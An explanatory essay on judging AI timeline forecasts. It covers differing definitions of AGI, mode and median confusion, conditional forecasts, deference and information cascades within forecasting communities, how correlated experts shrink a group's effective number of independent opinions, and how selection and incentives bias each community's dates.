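# How to weigh AI timeline forecasts from people who share a community: track records, unstated priors and base rates

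## What AI timeline forecasts are and why they are hard to check

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which some level of advanced artificial intelligence arrives. For example, a forecaster might put 10% on arrival by 2029, 50% by 2038 and 90% by 2090. Newspapers, and often the forecasters themselves, report only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most cognitive or economically valuable work at or above human level. Others are about transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Published dates range from "already here" to the twenty-second century.

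Most of these forecasts come from a few groups. Members of the effective altruist and rationalist forums, two overlapping online communities with a long interest in risks from AI, build models and scenarios and debate them in public. Staff of AI laboratories give dates in essays and interviews. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, notes that some laboratory leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Academic researchers mostly answer surveys. Superforecasters, generalists who are highly accurate on short-range and mostly geopolitical questions, answer the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that also includes experts and the public. Economists tend to forecast growth and jobs. Public sceptics argue that present methods will not lead to AGI, and often don't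 offer a date.

Each group is a community here because its members read, hire, fund or talk to one another enough to share assumptions. The communities disagree. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found more scepticism about explosive growth among academics than among researchers at AI laboratories.

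### Why the forecaster matters as well as the argument

A weather service issues thousands of forecasts, so anyone can count how often it rained when the service gave a 70% chance. If it rained on about 70% of those days, the service is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of AGI's arrival. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Waiting will only partly fix this, because AGI's arrival will give each forecaster a single result, which is hardly enough to test a probability. Someone who gave a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 will not have been clearly wrong, whether or not it arrives by then.

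People may not even agree on whether a forecast has come true. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). AGI was loosely defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The sample is too small to tell us much about the field as a whole, but it shows that some researchers disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

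A reader can judge a forecast by its argument alone only up to a point. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Much of the difference lies in judgement calls, such as how far to extend a trend, which an outsider cannot redo from scratch. The outsider therefore needs indirect evidence about the forecaster, including how they did on nearer-term questions, what they gain from a given answer and whose opinions they absorbed. Some nearer-term questions have already resolved. For example, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, reviewed the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario described.

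Forecasters often argue for a timeline without stating their prior, the probability they started from before counting a given piece of evidence. Suppose two people watch the same demonstration, and both consider it twice as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it is not. The demonstration then doubles the odds each of them gives to AGI within ten years. Someone who began at 5% moves to about 10%, while someone who began at 40% moves to about 57%. They remain far apart because their priors differed, and a reader who hears them discuss only the demonstration will not learn this.

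A published date may also reflect other people's forecasts. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments and evidence alone, while an all-things-considered view also takes account of what others think. An engineer whose own reading of the evidence points to 2032 might announce 2038 after learning that a panel she respects says 2050. Both of her dates are honest, but a reader who averages her 2038 with the panel's 2050 counts the panel's view twice. Forecasters seldom say which kind of view they are giving. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is an exception, as it labels the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of AI 2027's authors, as all-things-considered.

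### Which capability

A timeline forecast has to specify what it predicts before it can be compared with others, and the word "AGI" alone doesn't do that. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the same panel's median year for AGI, defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, was 2050. Both are "AI timelines", but their dates are twenty years apart. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) likewise gives separate forecasts for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence, which it defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

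Those milestones at least differ in difficulty. A stranger case comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed authors of papers at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as its lead researcher Katja Grace recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The third survey reached 2,778 authors, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the results in a journal in October 2025. The survey asked about two milestones:

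- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047.
- Full automation of labour exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2116.

The two dates are 69 years apart, and the content of the questions does not explain the gap. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to name an occupation they could not do, so the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts drew one sample and asked some participants the first question and others the second, so the dates do not come from separate surveys of different professions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called this the weirdest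 part of the exercise and noted that the paper's authors were confused by it too.

The puzzle remains in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 50% year for HLMI was now 2042 and the year for all occupations 2098, still 56 years apart, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio. AI Impacts does not claim to know why, but suspects that definitions and wording contribute. The response rate was 10%, which left 1,580 people in the analysis. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less at the venues from which it drew its addresses.

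| What has to arrive | Who answered, and when | 50% year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AGI, on the 90th-percentile definition | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| HLMI: every task | AI authors, October 2023 | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
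| HLMI: every task | AI authors, December 2024 | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Full automation: every occupation | AI authors, October 2023 | 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation: every occupation | AI authors, December 2024 | 2098 | Portfolio |

A sentence such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" can therefore accurately report the answers to one wording of a question but badly misreport the answers to a nearly equivalent one. Sarma and colleagues report that even changing only the framing, while keeping the same definition, moves the estimates by ten to fifteen years. The trend toward earlier dates is better supported than any particular date. With nearly constant wording, the forecast year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the year for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Both moved earlier again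 in the fourth survey. The comparison between 2022 and 2023 still calls for some caution, because the 2022 survey had only about 700 participants from two venues, as AI Impacts notes, while the 2023 survey drew on six.

### Existence, use or effect

A speaker who says that AGI "arrives" may be referring to technical capability, operational deployment or the transformation of society. Sarma and colleagues separate the three because a laboratory could hold a system for months before selling it, and firms could take a decade to reorganise around it.

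The AI Impacts questions are about capability. The instruction in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was "Think feasibility, not adoption", and it applied to occupations as well as tasks. This is easy to miss, and Sarma and colleagues themselves describe the full-automation date as one that requires economic deployment on top of capability. That would make the 69-year gap between the two dates look reasonable, since machines could do the work by 2047 and the economy would take until 2116 to adopt them. Respondents may well have been thinking along those lines, but if so, they weren't following the survey's instruction.

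Economists mostly forecast AI's effects. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, which the Taiwanese news site udn covered in *金融時報調查*, 54% expected AI to raise growth and productivity markedly in many or nearly all G20 countries over the next ten years, and the respondents overall did not foresee mass unemployment. The survey does not show whether the economists reject a laboratory's prediction of AGI in 2028, as their answers might suggest, or accept the date and expect slow adoption.

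*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out the economic effects of three assumed paths of AI. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even then, AI performs slightly less than half of today's cognitive work, so the economy could be in upheaval while people do not yet use AI for most of the work that a strict definition of AGI covers.

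### Mode, median and spread

The year in a forecast may be a median or a mode, the single most likely year. AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late, so timeline distributions usually have a long late tail, and the mode then falls before the median. For example, a forecaster writing in 2025 might give AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the remaining 45% spread over later years and "never". Her mode would be 2027, even though she thinks it 82% likely that AGI will not arrive that year, and her median would be 2030.

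*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known case of readers mistaking a mode for a median. It describes an AI company automating its own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to play events all the way through. Such a scenario has to give each event a single date, however wide a range of dates its authors consider plausible.

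The AI 2027 team's forecasts varied widely. Scott Alexander, a member of the team, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the runaway stage in which AI speeds up AI research) had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still the single year he considered most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning that AI would progress more slowly in about four out of five possible futures.

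The misreading later led the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent to compare the authors' new medians with the old modal year and so overstate how much the forecasts had lengthened, as the AI Futures Project complained. The team's forecasts did lengthen during 2025, but they appear to have shortened again, judging by the title of a November 2026 update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title doesn't give a probability, so a reader who quotes it should first check whether 2027 is the authors' median or their mode.

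AI Impacts got its survey median of 2047 by fitting a curve to each respondent's answers, averaging the curves, and taking the year in which the average crossed 50%. That year need not be close to what any particular respondent believes. Tom Adamczewski re-analysed the data in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooling the questions about tasks and occupations. He found that the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. He recommends replacing the median year with two points of the distribution, which, unlike a single year, show how unsure the respondents are. In his analysis, those points are 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

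### Conditions

Many forecasts are conditional. The researchers surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave their dates on the assumption that science continues undisrupted, a condition that is stated in the abstract but rarely appears in headlines. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that progress runs as fast as is technically feasible, and its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, gives an idea of how much the dates depend on that assumption. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence to 2040; the AI Futures Project writes that it would have come in 2030 without their action. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so the "2040" in the title is not its forecast. The assumption of full speed is also less safe than it once was, now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slower pace, as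 udn mentions.

To turn a conditional forecast into a plain one, the reader needs the probability of the condition and some idea of what happens if it fails:

P(arrival by year *T*) = P(condition) × P(arrival by *T*, given the condition) + P(no condition) × P(arrival by *T*, given no condition)

The LEAP figure for AGI shows the size of the correction. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median year on condition that this happens. If it does not happen, the second term is zero. A person who held both of these views would therefore give 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, to AGI by 2050, and would reach 50% only some years later. (Medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly across a whole panel, so 40% is an approximation.)

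Every forecast also depends on what its author knew at the time, which may be well before the publication date. The journal article of October 2025 reports opinions from October 2023. In November 2026, three years after those opinions were collected, the news site Vive USA still presented them as new in *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, although AI Impacts had already published newer answers that forecast an earlier date. Vive USA also promised in its headline to give the year in which AI would take control, but acknowledged in the article that the survey doesn't predict this.

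### A public statement rewritten

Suppose that on 15 October 2026 the head of an AI company, invented for this example, tells an interviewer: "AGI is two or three years away." The words settle almost nothing. They leave open which tasks count, whether a system inside the laboratory would do, whether 2029 is the likeliest year or the middle one, and what the speaker assumes about regulation. An interviewer with four more questions might have come away with this:

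> As of 15 October 2026, the speaker gives a 50% probability that by 31 October 2029 an AI system will exist, released or not, that can do any job a person can do entirely at a computer. The system must do each job at least as well as the median professional in that job and at no greater cost. A named panel of outside evaluators will decide by majority vote whether such a system exists. The speaker gives a 15% probability that one will exist by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2036. All three figures assume that no law or agreement halts the training of the largest models for more than six months. The speaker gives a 75% probability that this assumption will hold. If it doesn't, the speaker's probability for 31 October 2029 is 20%.

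When a forecaster can't be asked what they meant, it is most honest to work with two versions of the forecast, one with 2029 as the mode and one with 2029 as the median, and check whether the difference affects the conclusion. In this case the speaker's answers are available, and they give a probability of 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 42.5% for the three years discussed in the interview. Because this is below 50%, the speaker's median without the condition falls after those three years.

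## Finding out whose judgement a forecast rests on

A forecast can be precisely specified and still contain little of the forecaster's own judgement. If fifty people adopt a respected colleague's median, all fifty forecasts rest on that colleague's judgement. Deference means adopting a belief, or moving towards it, because someone else holds it. It is often sensible, since few people have months to spend on the question, but it misleads listeners who don't know it has happened.

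Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that many members of the effective altruist and rationalist forums quoted dates but few had worked one out for themselves. They also seldom said where their dates came from. Members therefore treated one another's dates as independent when, he feared, all of them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke had not counted, so ten is only an illustrative number. He expected members to mistake repetition for evidence and hold their dates too firmly, and the community to believe it had more or less settled the question. He also expected groups of people who talk a lot to converge for no good reason, and people to go on deferring badly because they could avoid defending their choice of whom to trust by not disclosing it.

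A commenter under Clarke's post recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. They believed it because smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis was right, and it happened about a year later, but the dozen forecasts still counted as roughly one. Tracing a view to its source shows how many judgements it rests on, but not how accurate the source is.

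### The deference survey of October 2022

Clarke advertised a survey alongside his argument to find out whom people deferred to on AI timelines, and 91 users of the two forums answered. Clarke and McCaffary (2023) published the results in *Deference on AI timelines*. Respondents named the person or source they deferred to most, then their second and third choices. They could also name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

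"Myself" and Ajeya Cotra were the most frequent answers, each at least twice as common as any other. Cotra wrote the biological anchors report, an influential model of when AI would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down. Clarke and McCaffary also tried a weighted count, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The results were similar overall, with small changes in the order.

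Some of these people held highly correlated views, in the sense that they relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke and McCaffary also grouped the answers:

- Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report formed a cluster named after Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.
- Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, formed another.
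- Kokotajlo had a cluster to himself, as did "myself".
- All other answers went into a remainder, which included the forecasting platform Metaculus.

Their grouping, which they presented as one reasonable option among several, puts the five people named most often into only three clusters. This gives Clarke's suspicion some support. The popularity of "myself" as an answer counts against it, but perhaps not by much, because having your own view carries prestige on these forums. One reader suggested that the survey really shows whom people *claim* to defer to. Someone in the discussion under the results also suggested that some of the less popular sources may defer to the popular ones, in which case the survey understates how much people defer to the popular sources.

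Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents probably don't represent forum users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. They ranked their sources without saying how much weight they gave each one. They also had to decide for themselves how much checking makes a borrowed opinion their own, and may have decided differently. Clarke wrote in the comments on his earlier post that someone who finds an argument convincing and adopts its conclusion is not deferring. Another commenter replied that it's hard to tell from the inside whether you are convinced or deferring. A listener who hears "AI is *N* years away because of these technical reasons" may believe that the reasons persuaded her when the speaker's standing did. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments.

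The survey is best read as a record of one community in 2022. It predates several sources that people now quote, including *AI 2027* and the LEAP panel. Even at the time, other groups weighted the sources differently. A reader of the results pointed out that the research organisation Epoch had given more weight to Metaculus and to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and less to Cotra.

### How an information cascade forms

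People can end up repeating one another even if each of them reasons well. In an information cascade, people announce their opinions one after another, and at some point each does best to follow the earlier announcements, whatever their own evidence suggests.

Suppose AGI will arrive either early or late, and the two start out equally likely. Several forecasters study the evidence in private, and each gets a reading, "early" or "late", that is right two times out of three. They announce their conclusions one at a time. Each hears the earlier conclusions but not the readings behind them. If the evidence available to them is evenly balanced, they go with their own reading.

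1. Ines reads "early" and announces it. Her listeners now put the odds of early arrival at 2 to 1.
2. Omar also reads "early" and announces it. He would have announced "late" if he had read "late", so his announcement is informative, and the odds rise to 4 to 1.
3. Petra reads "late". This halves the odds she has heard, to 2 to 1, but early arrival is still the better bet, so she announces "early".
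4. Tom realises that Petra would have said "early" whatever she had read, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the position she was in, and he too will announce "early" regardless of his reading. So will everyone after him.

An outsider who hears ten people say "early" and assumes they are independent will compute odds of 1,024 to 1. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, because only Ines and Omar revealed anything. With these numbers, the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five, compared with one time in three for a single forecaster. If a hundred forecasters had pooled their private readings, the majority would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times.

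Real forecasters publish medians, ranges and arguments, so they reveal more of their private evidence than the people in this example do. The rest is easy to add. Petra could have said "my own reading is late, though overall I'd bet on early", and if Tom had also read "late", he would have found the evidence evenly balanced. Some forecasters do this. One, who gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years, usually states probabilities close to their independent impression, specifically to avoid cascades. Taking account of other experts would make this forecaster's distribution slightly wider and its median slightly later. The forecaster also admits that the impression isn't fully independent, because it grew out of conversations with many people.

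A forecaster with early dates has argued that cascades in the community worried about AI made its timelines longer. The forecaster had polled people on their independent impressions and their all-things-considered views, and the independent impressions were notably earlier. People who expected AGI within fifteen years also often kept quiet, or were evasive about their reasons, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. Early dates also sounded crazier to the public than late ones.

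The forecaster rightly called this evidence weak, because people who had sensibly moved their forecasts later after listening to well-informed outsiders would have answered the poll the same way, without any cascade. The point about stigma is also dated, now that laboratory leaders predict AGI within a few years. But the poll suggests a useful check. If a community's members publish both kinds of view, the difference between them shows whether deference is moving their forecasts earlier or later.

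### When agreement adds evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers whether a novice facing two disagreeing experts should side with the one who has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. The disciples are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but a second or a hundredth disciple gives the novice no further reason to agree. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible when four people repeat it if they all heard it from the same source.

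His argument uses Bayes' rule. An expert's opinion is evidence for a claim to the extent that the expert is more likely to hold it if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the claim is that AGI will arrive by 2035, and a novice starts at 25%. An expert would endorse the claim with probability 60% if it is true and 30% if it is false. Her endorsement therefore doubles the novice's odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, and raises the probability to 40%. Then a colleague of hers endorses the claim as well. For this to add anything, the following has to hold:

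P(colleague agrees | expert endorses, claim true) > P(colleague agrees | expert endorses, claim false)

If the colleague would agree with the expert 80% of the time whether she was right or wrong, the two 80% figures cancel and the novice should stay at 40%. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The same cancellation happens at 40% or 100%, so the colleague doesn't have to be a slavish follower to fit the description. His agreement supports the claim only if he would have been more likely to dissent had the expert been wrong. If he agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, his agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the novice moves to 50%. A fully independent colleague as reliable as the expert would have moved the novice to 57%.

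Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can earn this extra weight. The colleague may have reached it independently, as a second eyewitness would. Or he may have started from the expert's reasons, looked for objections she hadn't considered, and found that those objections failed. Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another.

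Other philosophers think Goldman discounts followers too heavily. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule, arguing that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and offers a qualified defence of giving weight to the number of experts on each side. Jennifer Lackey objects that followers differ in what they check, as Barnett (2019) explains in *Belief Dependence*. One follower may double-check the answer before adopting it, and a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. Another may check only the source, but even that is some evidence that the source is reliable. By this reasoning, Cotra's many followers in the deference survey added some evidence if they had examined her record or her reasoning before trusting her, but much less if they trusted her because everybody else did.

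This is less of a clash than it looks, because a follower who checks would sometimes have refused to follow, and so passes Goldman's own test. Barnett's version of the test is easier to apply. One opinion depends completely on another, and adds nothing to it, if anyone who knew the other could have predicted it with certainty. He imagines one person who sexes chickens by their head movements and millions who do it by their strut, with both methods 90% reliable. When the millions say "male" and the one says "female", the chicken is about equally likely to be either, because the millions are all applying one method, even though none of them has copied anyone. Likewise, if thirty forecasters extend the same trend line by the same rule, their thirty dates are about as much evidence as one, even if the forecasters have never met.

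Predictability can also reveal that a forecast depends partly on the opinion of someone the forecaster disagrees with, which is easy to mistake for independence. A commenter under Clarke's post called this anti-deference, and described people in AI safety who hear the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that deep learning can't produce AGI and become more confident that AGI is near because the argument comes from him. Sceptics can likewise become more doubtful that AGI is near because a laboratory promotes the idea in its press releases.

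### How many opinions a group is worth

Most groups of forecasters lie somewhere between complete dependence and none. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. For *n* equally accurate forecasters, with the same correlation *r* between the errors of any two of them, the effective number of independent forecasters is

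*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as precise as the group's. Each forecaster's error can be split into a shared part, which is the same for everyone in the group, and a personal part. When *r* is 0.6, the shared part makes up 60% of the variance (the average squared error) and the personal part 40%. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the personal part from 40% to 4%, because personal errors tend to cancel, but leaves the shared 60% unchanged. The average therefore has 64% of a single forecaster's variance, so the group is worth 1/0.64, or about 1.6, independent forecasters. Adding more people doesn't reduce the shared part, so the group can never be worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

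If each forecaster is typically off by ten years, the average of these ten forecasters will be off by about eight years, compared with about three for ten independent forecasters.

| Correlation *r* | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

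Adding an eleventh member of the same community to the ten with *r* = 0.6 raises the group's worth from 1.56 to 1.57 independent forecasters. Adding an equally accurate outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs raises it to 2.56, if the outsider's forecast gets about 39% of the total weight. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a related result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals. Outsiders may be independent because they worked alone or because they look at the problem differently. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that both kinds of independence make a mistaken consensus less likely because they bring in more varied criticism.

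A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme. In one experiment that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These are correlations between judgements, and they probably overstate the correlation between errors, because independent judges who all track the truth well will still make highly correlated judgements. However, Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed expert panels whose answers could be compared with known outcomes and found only modest dependence in how close the experts' medians came to the truth. He also found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well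 a panel performed.

### Judging the correlation

Nobody can calculate *r* for forecasts of AGI, because the errors are unknown until AGI arrives. A reader has to estimate *r* from indirect evidence.

Shared sources are the most informative sign that forecasts are not independent. Broomell and Budescu modelled why experts' judgements correlate and found that the correlation among the pieces of information the experts use is central. If benchmark scores and revenue rise and fall together, a forecaster who watches one and a forecaster who watches the other will mostly be wrong together, even if they think they differ.

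Co-authorship or a shared employer or funder also suggests a high *r*, because colleagues who have debated their disagreements tend to have the same remaining blind spots. They can still forecast different dates, as members of the *AI 2027* team did when they gave different medians.

Revisions are harder to interpret when several people change their median forecasts in the same month, so it helps to check what happened just before. Forecasters who have never spoken to one another may all respond to a striking new model, but a colleague's essay influences only those who read it and trust its author. A shared reaction to either can be mistaken, but only a reaction to the essay suggests deference.

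A crude way to estimate *r* is to list the assumptions the date depends on and count how many the whole group shares. If there are five of about equal importance and the group shares three, *r* is roughly 0.6. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found that people's direct estimates of a correlation varied less than estimates from other methods, and that averaging the results of several methods could improve accuracy. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that asking more people generally helps much more than using more methods. Two or three readers should therefore each guess *r* and average their guesses.

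The result will still be rough, because the formula assumes that forecasters are equally accurate and equally correlated with one another, and because timeline errors are lopsided. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact value of *r* once it is high. For ten forecasters, any value from 0.4 to 0.8 gives an effective number between 2.2 and 1.2, far below ten.

When forecasters explain their evidence, a reader can check it for overlap instead of guessing. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) recommend combining people's evidence instead of their probabilities. In their example, Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10, 3 of them heads, so both put the chance of heads at 0.3. If they watched different tosses, they have seen 110 between them. If Beatrice's 10 were among Ahmed's 100, they have seen only 100,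 and her opinion adds nothing. Similarly, a trend that two forecasters both cite should count once, and anything only one of them knows should be added to it.

### What to ask a forecaster

Clarke's advice is to ask anyone who offers a date how they arrived at it. He gives examples of good answers, such as having put one's own numbers into the biological anchors model after half an hour's thought, or having no independent view and not knowing whom to trust. These questions draw out that kind of answer:

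- What date would you give if you ignored what everyone else thinks, and what date do you give overall?
- Whose opinion has moved you most, and by how many years?
- If that person's median moved ten years later tomorrow, with no reasons given, how far would yours move?
- Which of the arguments or figures behind your date have you checked yourself, and what would have made you reject them?
- When did you last change your date, and what had you just read or heard?
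- Who is the best-informed person who disagrees with you, and how did you come across their case?

Suppose three colleagues all forecast 2033, and a reader asks them these questions. Ruth says she built her own model. Sanjay put his own numbers into Ruth's model and rejected one of her assumptions. Lena trusts Ruth, and would move to 2043 if Ruth did. Ruth's forecast counts in full and Sanjay's in part. Lena's adds nothing to Ruth's unless Lena had good reasons for trusting Ruth that the reader didn't already know.

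## Estimating how membership selects and shifts forecasts

A forecaster who copies nobody may still give a date typical of her group, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Surveys found that Anthropic's staff were more than twice as likely as US adults to expect a Nobel-level discovery from AI by 2030. People who already expected fast progress may have been more likely to apply for a job there (selection), or staff may have moved towards their colleagues' opinions after joining (conformity). They may own shares that gain value when investors expect fast progress (an incentive), or they may know more about AI than the public does. The survey result fits all of these explanations, so it can't show how far to trust the staff's forecasts.

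### What each mechanism would look like

Selection can produce a large majority without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 500 of 1,000 equally well-informed graduates expect AGI by 2035 and 500 don't. Of those who expect it, 8% go into AGI research, compared with 2% of the others. The field gains 50 people, and 40 of them (80%) expect AGI by 2035, although the graduates were evenly divided. An analyst who knew both joining rates could recover the even split, since 40/0.08 and 10/0.02 both equal 500. But to learn the rates, someone would have to ask graduates for their forecasts before they chose careers, including those who later entered other fields.

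Conformity appears after people join, when their forecasts change in ways that those of similar people outside the group don't. Some members adopt a senior figure's position to fit in or to win resources, and a few take up an odd opinion because it makes them interesting. Discussion alone doesn't always produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and domain experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured deliberation. Colleagues who depend on one another for jobs and friendship probably feel more pressure to agree than tournament participants do.

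An incentive may change what people say without changing what they believe. The clearest sign would be a forecast that changes when the reward changes but the evidence doesn't. For example, an executive might say 2029 to investors and 2036 in an anonymous survey, or an employee might give a later date soon after selling her shares.

### Which way each community leans

The directions in this table are informed guesses from each group's circumstances. Hardly any of them rest on measurements.

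| Community | Who joins | Pressure from peers | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruist and rationalist forums | Earlier | Earlier, though stigma once pushed later | Earlier, if grants follow urgency |
| AI laboratory staff | Earlier | Earlier | Mostly earlier |
| Academic AI researchers | Earlier than the public | Later | Mixed |
| Superforecasters | Unclear | Unclear | Accuracy on short-range questions |
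| Public sceptics | Later | Later | Later |

One label per group isn't enough, because selection and social pressure can shift forecasts in opposite directions. Enthusiasm for AI may have drawn academics into the field, but a professor who predicts AGI within five years risks sounding strange to colleagues, so she may publish a later date than the one she believes.

Laboratory staff have the most obvious financial stake. Early dates can attract investors and recruits, but they can also attract regulators, so a company may prefer to sound cautious to legislators. Sceptics have a stake too, since those whose audience comes for scepticism may lose followers by conceding that AGI is close. They can also avoid a failed forecast by never giving a date. Even in AI safety, it isn't certain that early dates help people win funding. A forum commenter has argued that funders tend to be generalists who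 favour economic arguments, and so react too little to technical evidence.

One forecaster with early dates conceded that selection pushes the community worried about AI towards early forecasts, but suspected that the pressures towards late ones are stronger overall. In this view, people fear looking like cranks, want to sound sober, and often know little about the history of technology. The forecaster may be right, though the conclusion is convenient for someone with early dates. The forecaster's advice to work through the question itself before trying to add up everyone's biases is easier to accept.

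Every group has these problems. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism, looked at forecasts from five types of expert and found none especially reliable.

### AI Impacts' estimate of the selection bias

In an early, undated analysis, AI Impacts tried to estimate the size of the selection effect. It assumed that a person's timeline depends on their knowledge of AI and on unrelated factors such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to enter AI, and the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to specialise in AGI. Both groups should therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they knew as much about AI.

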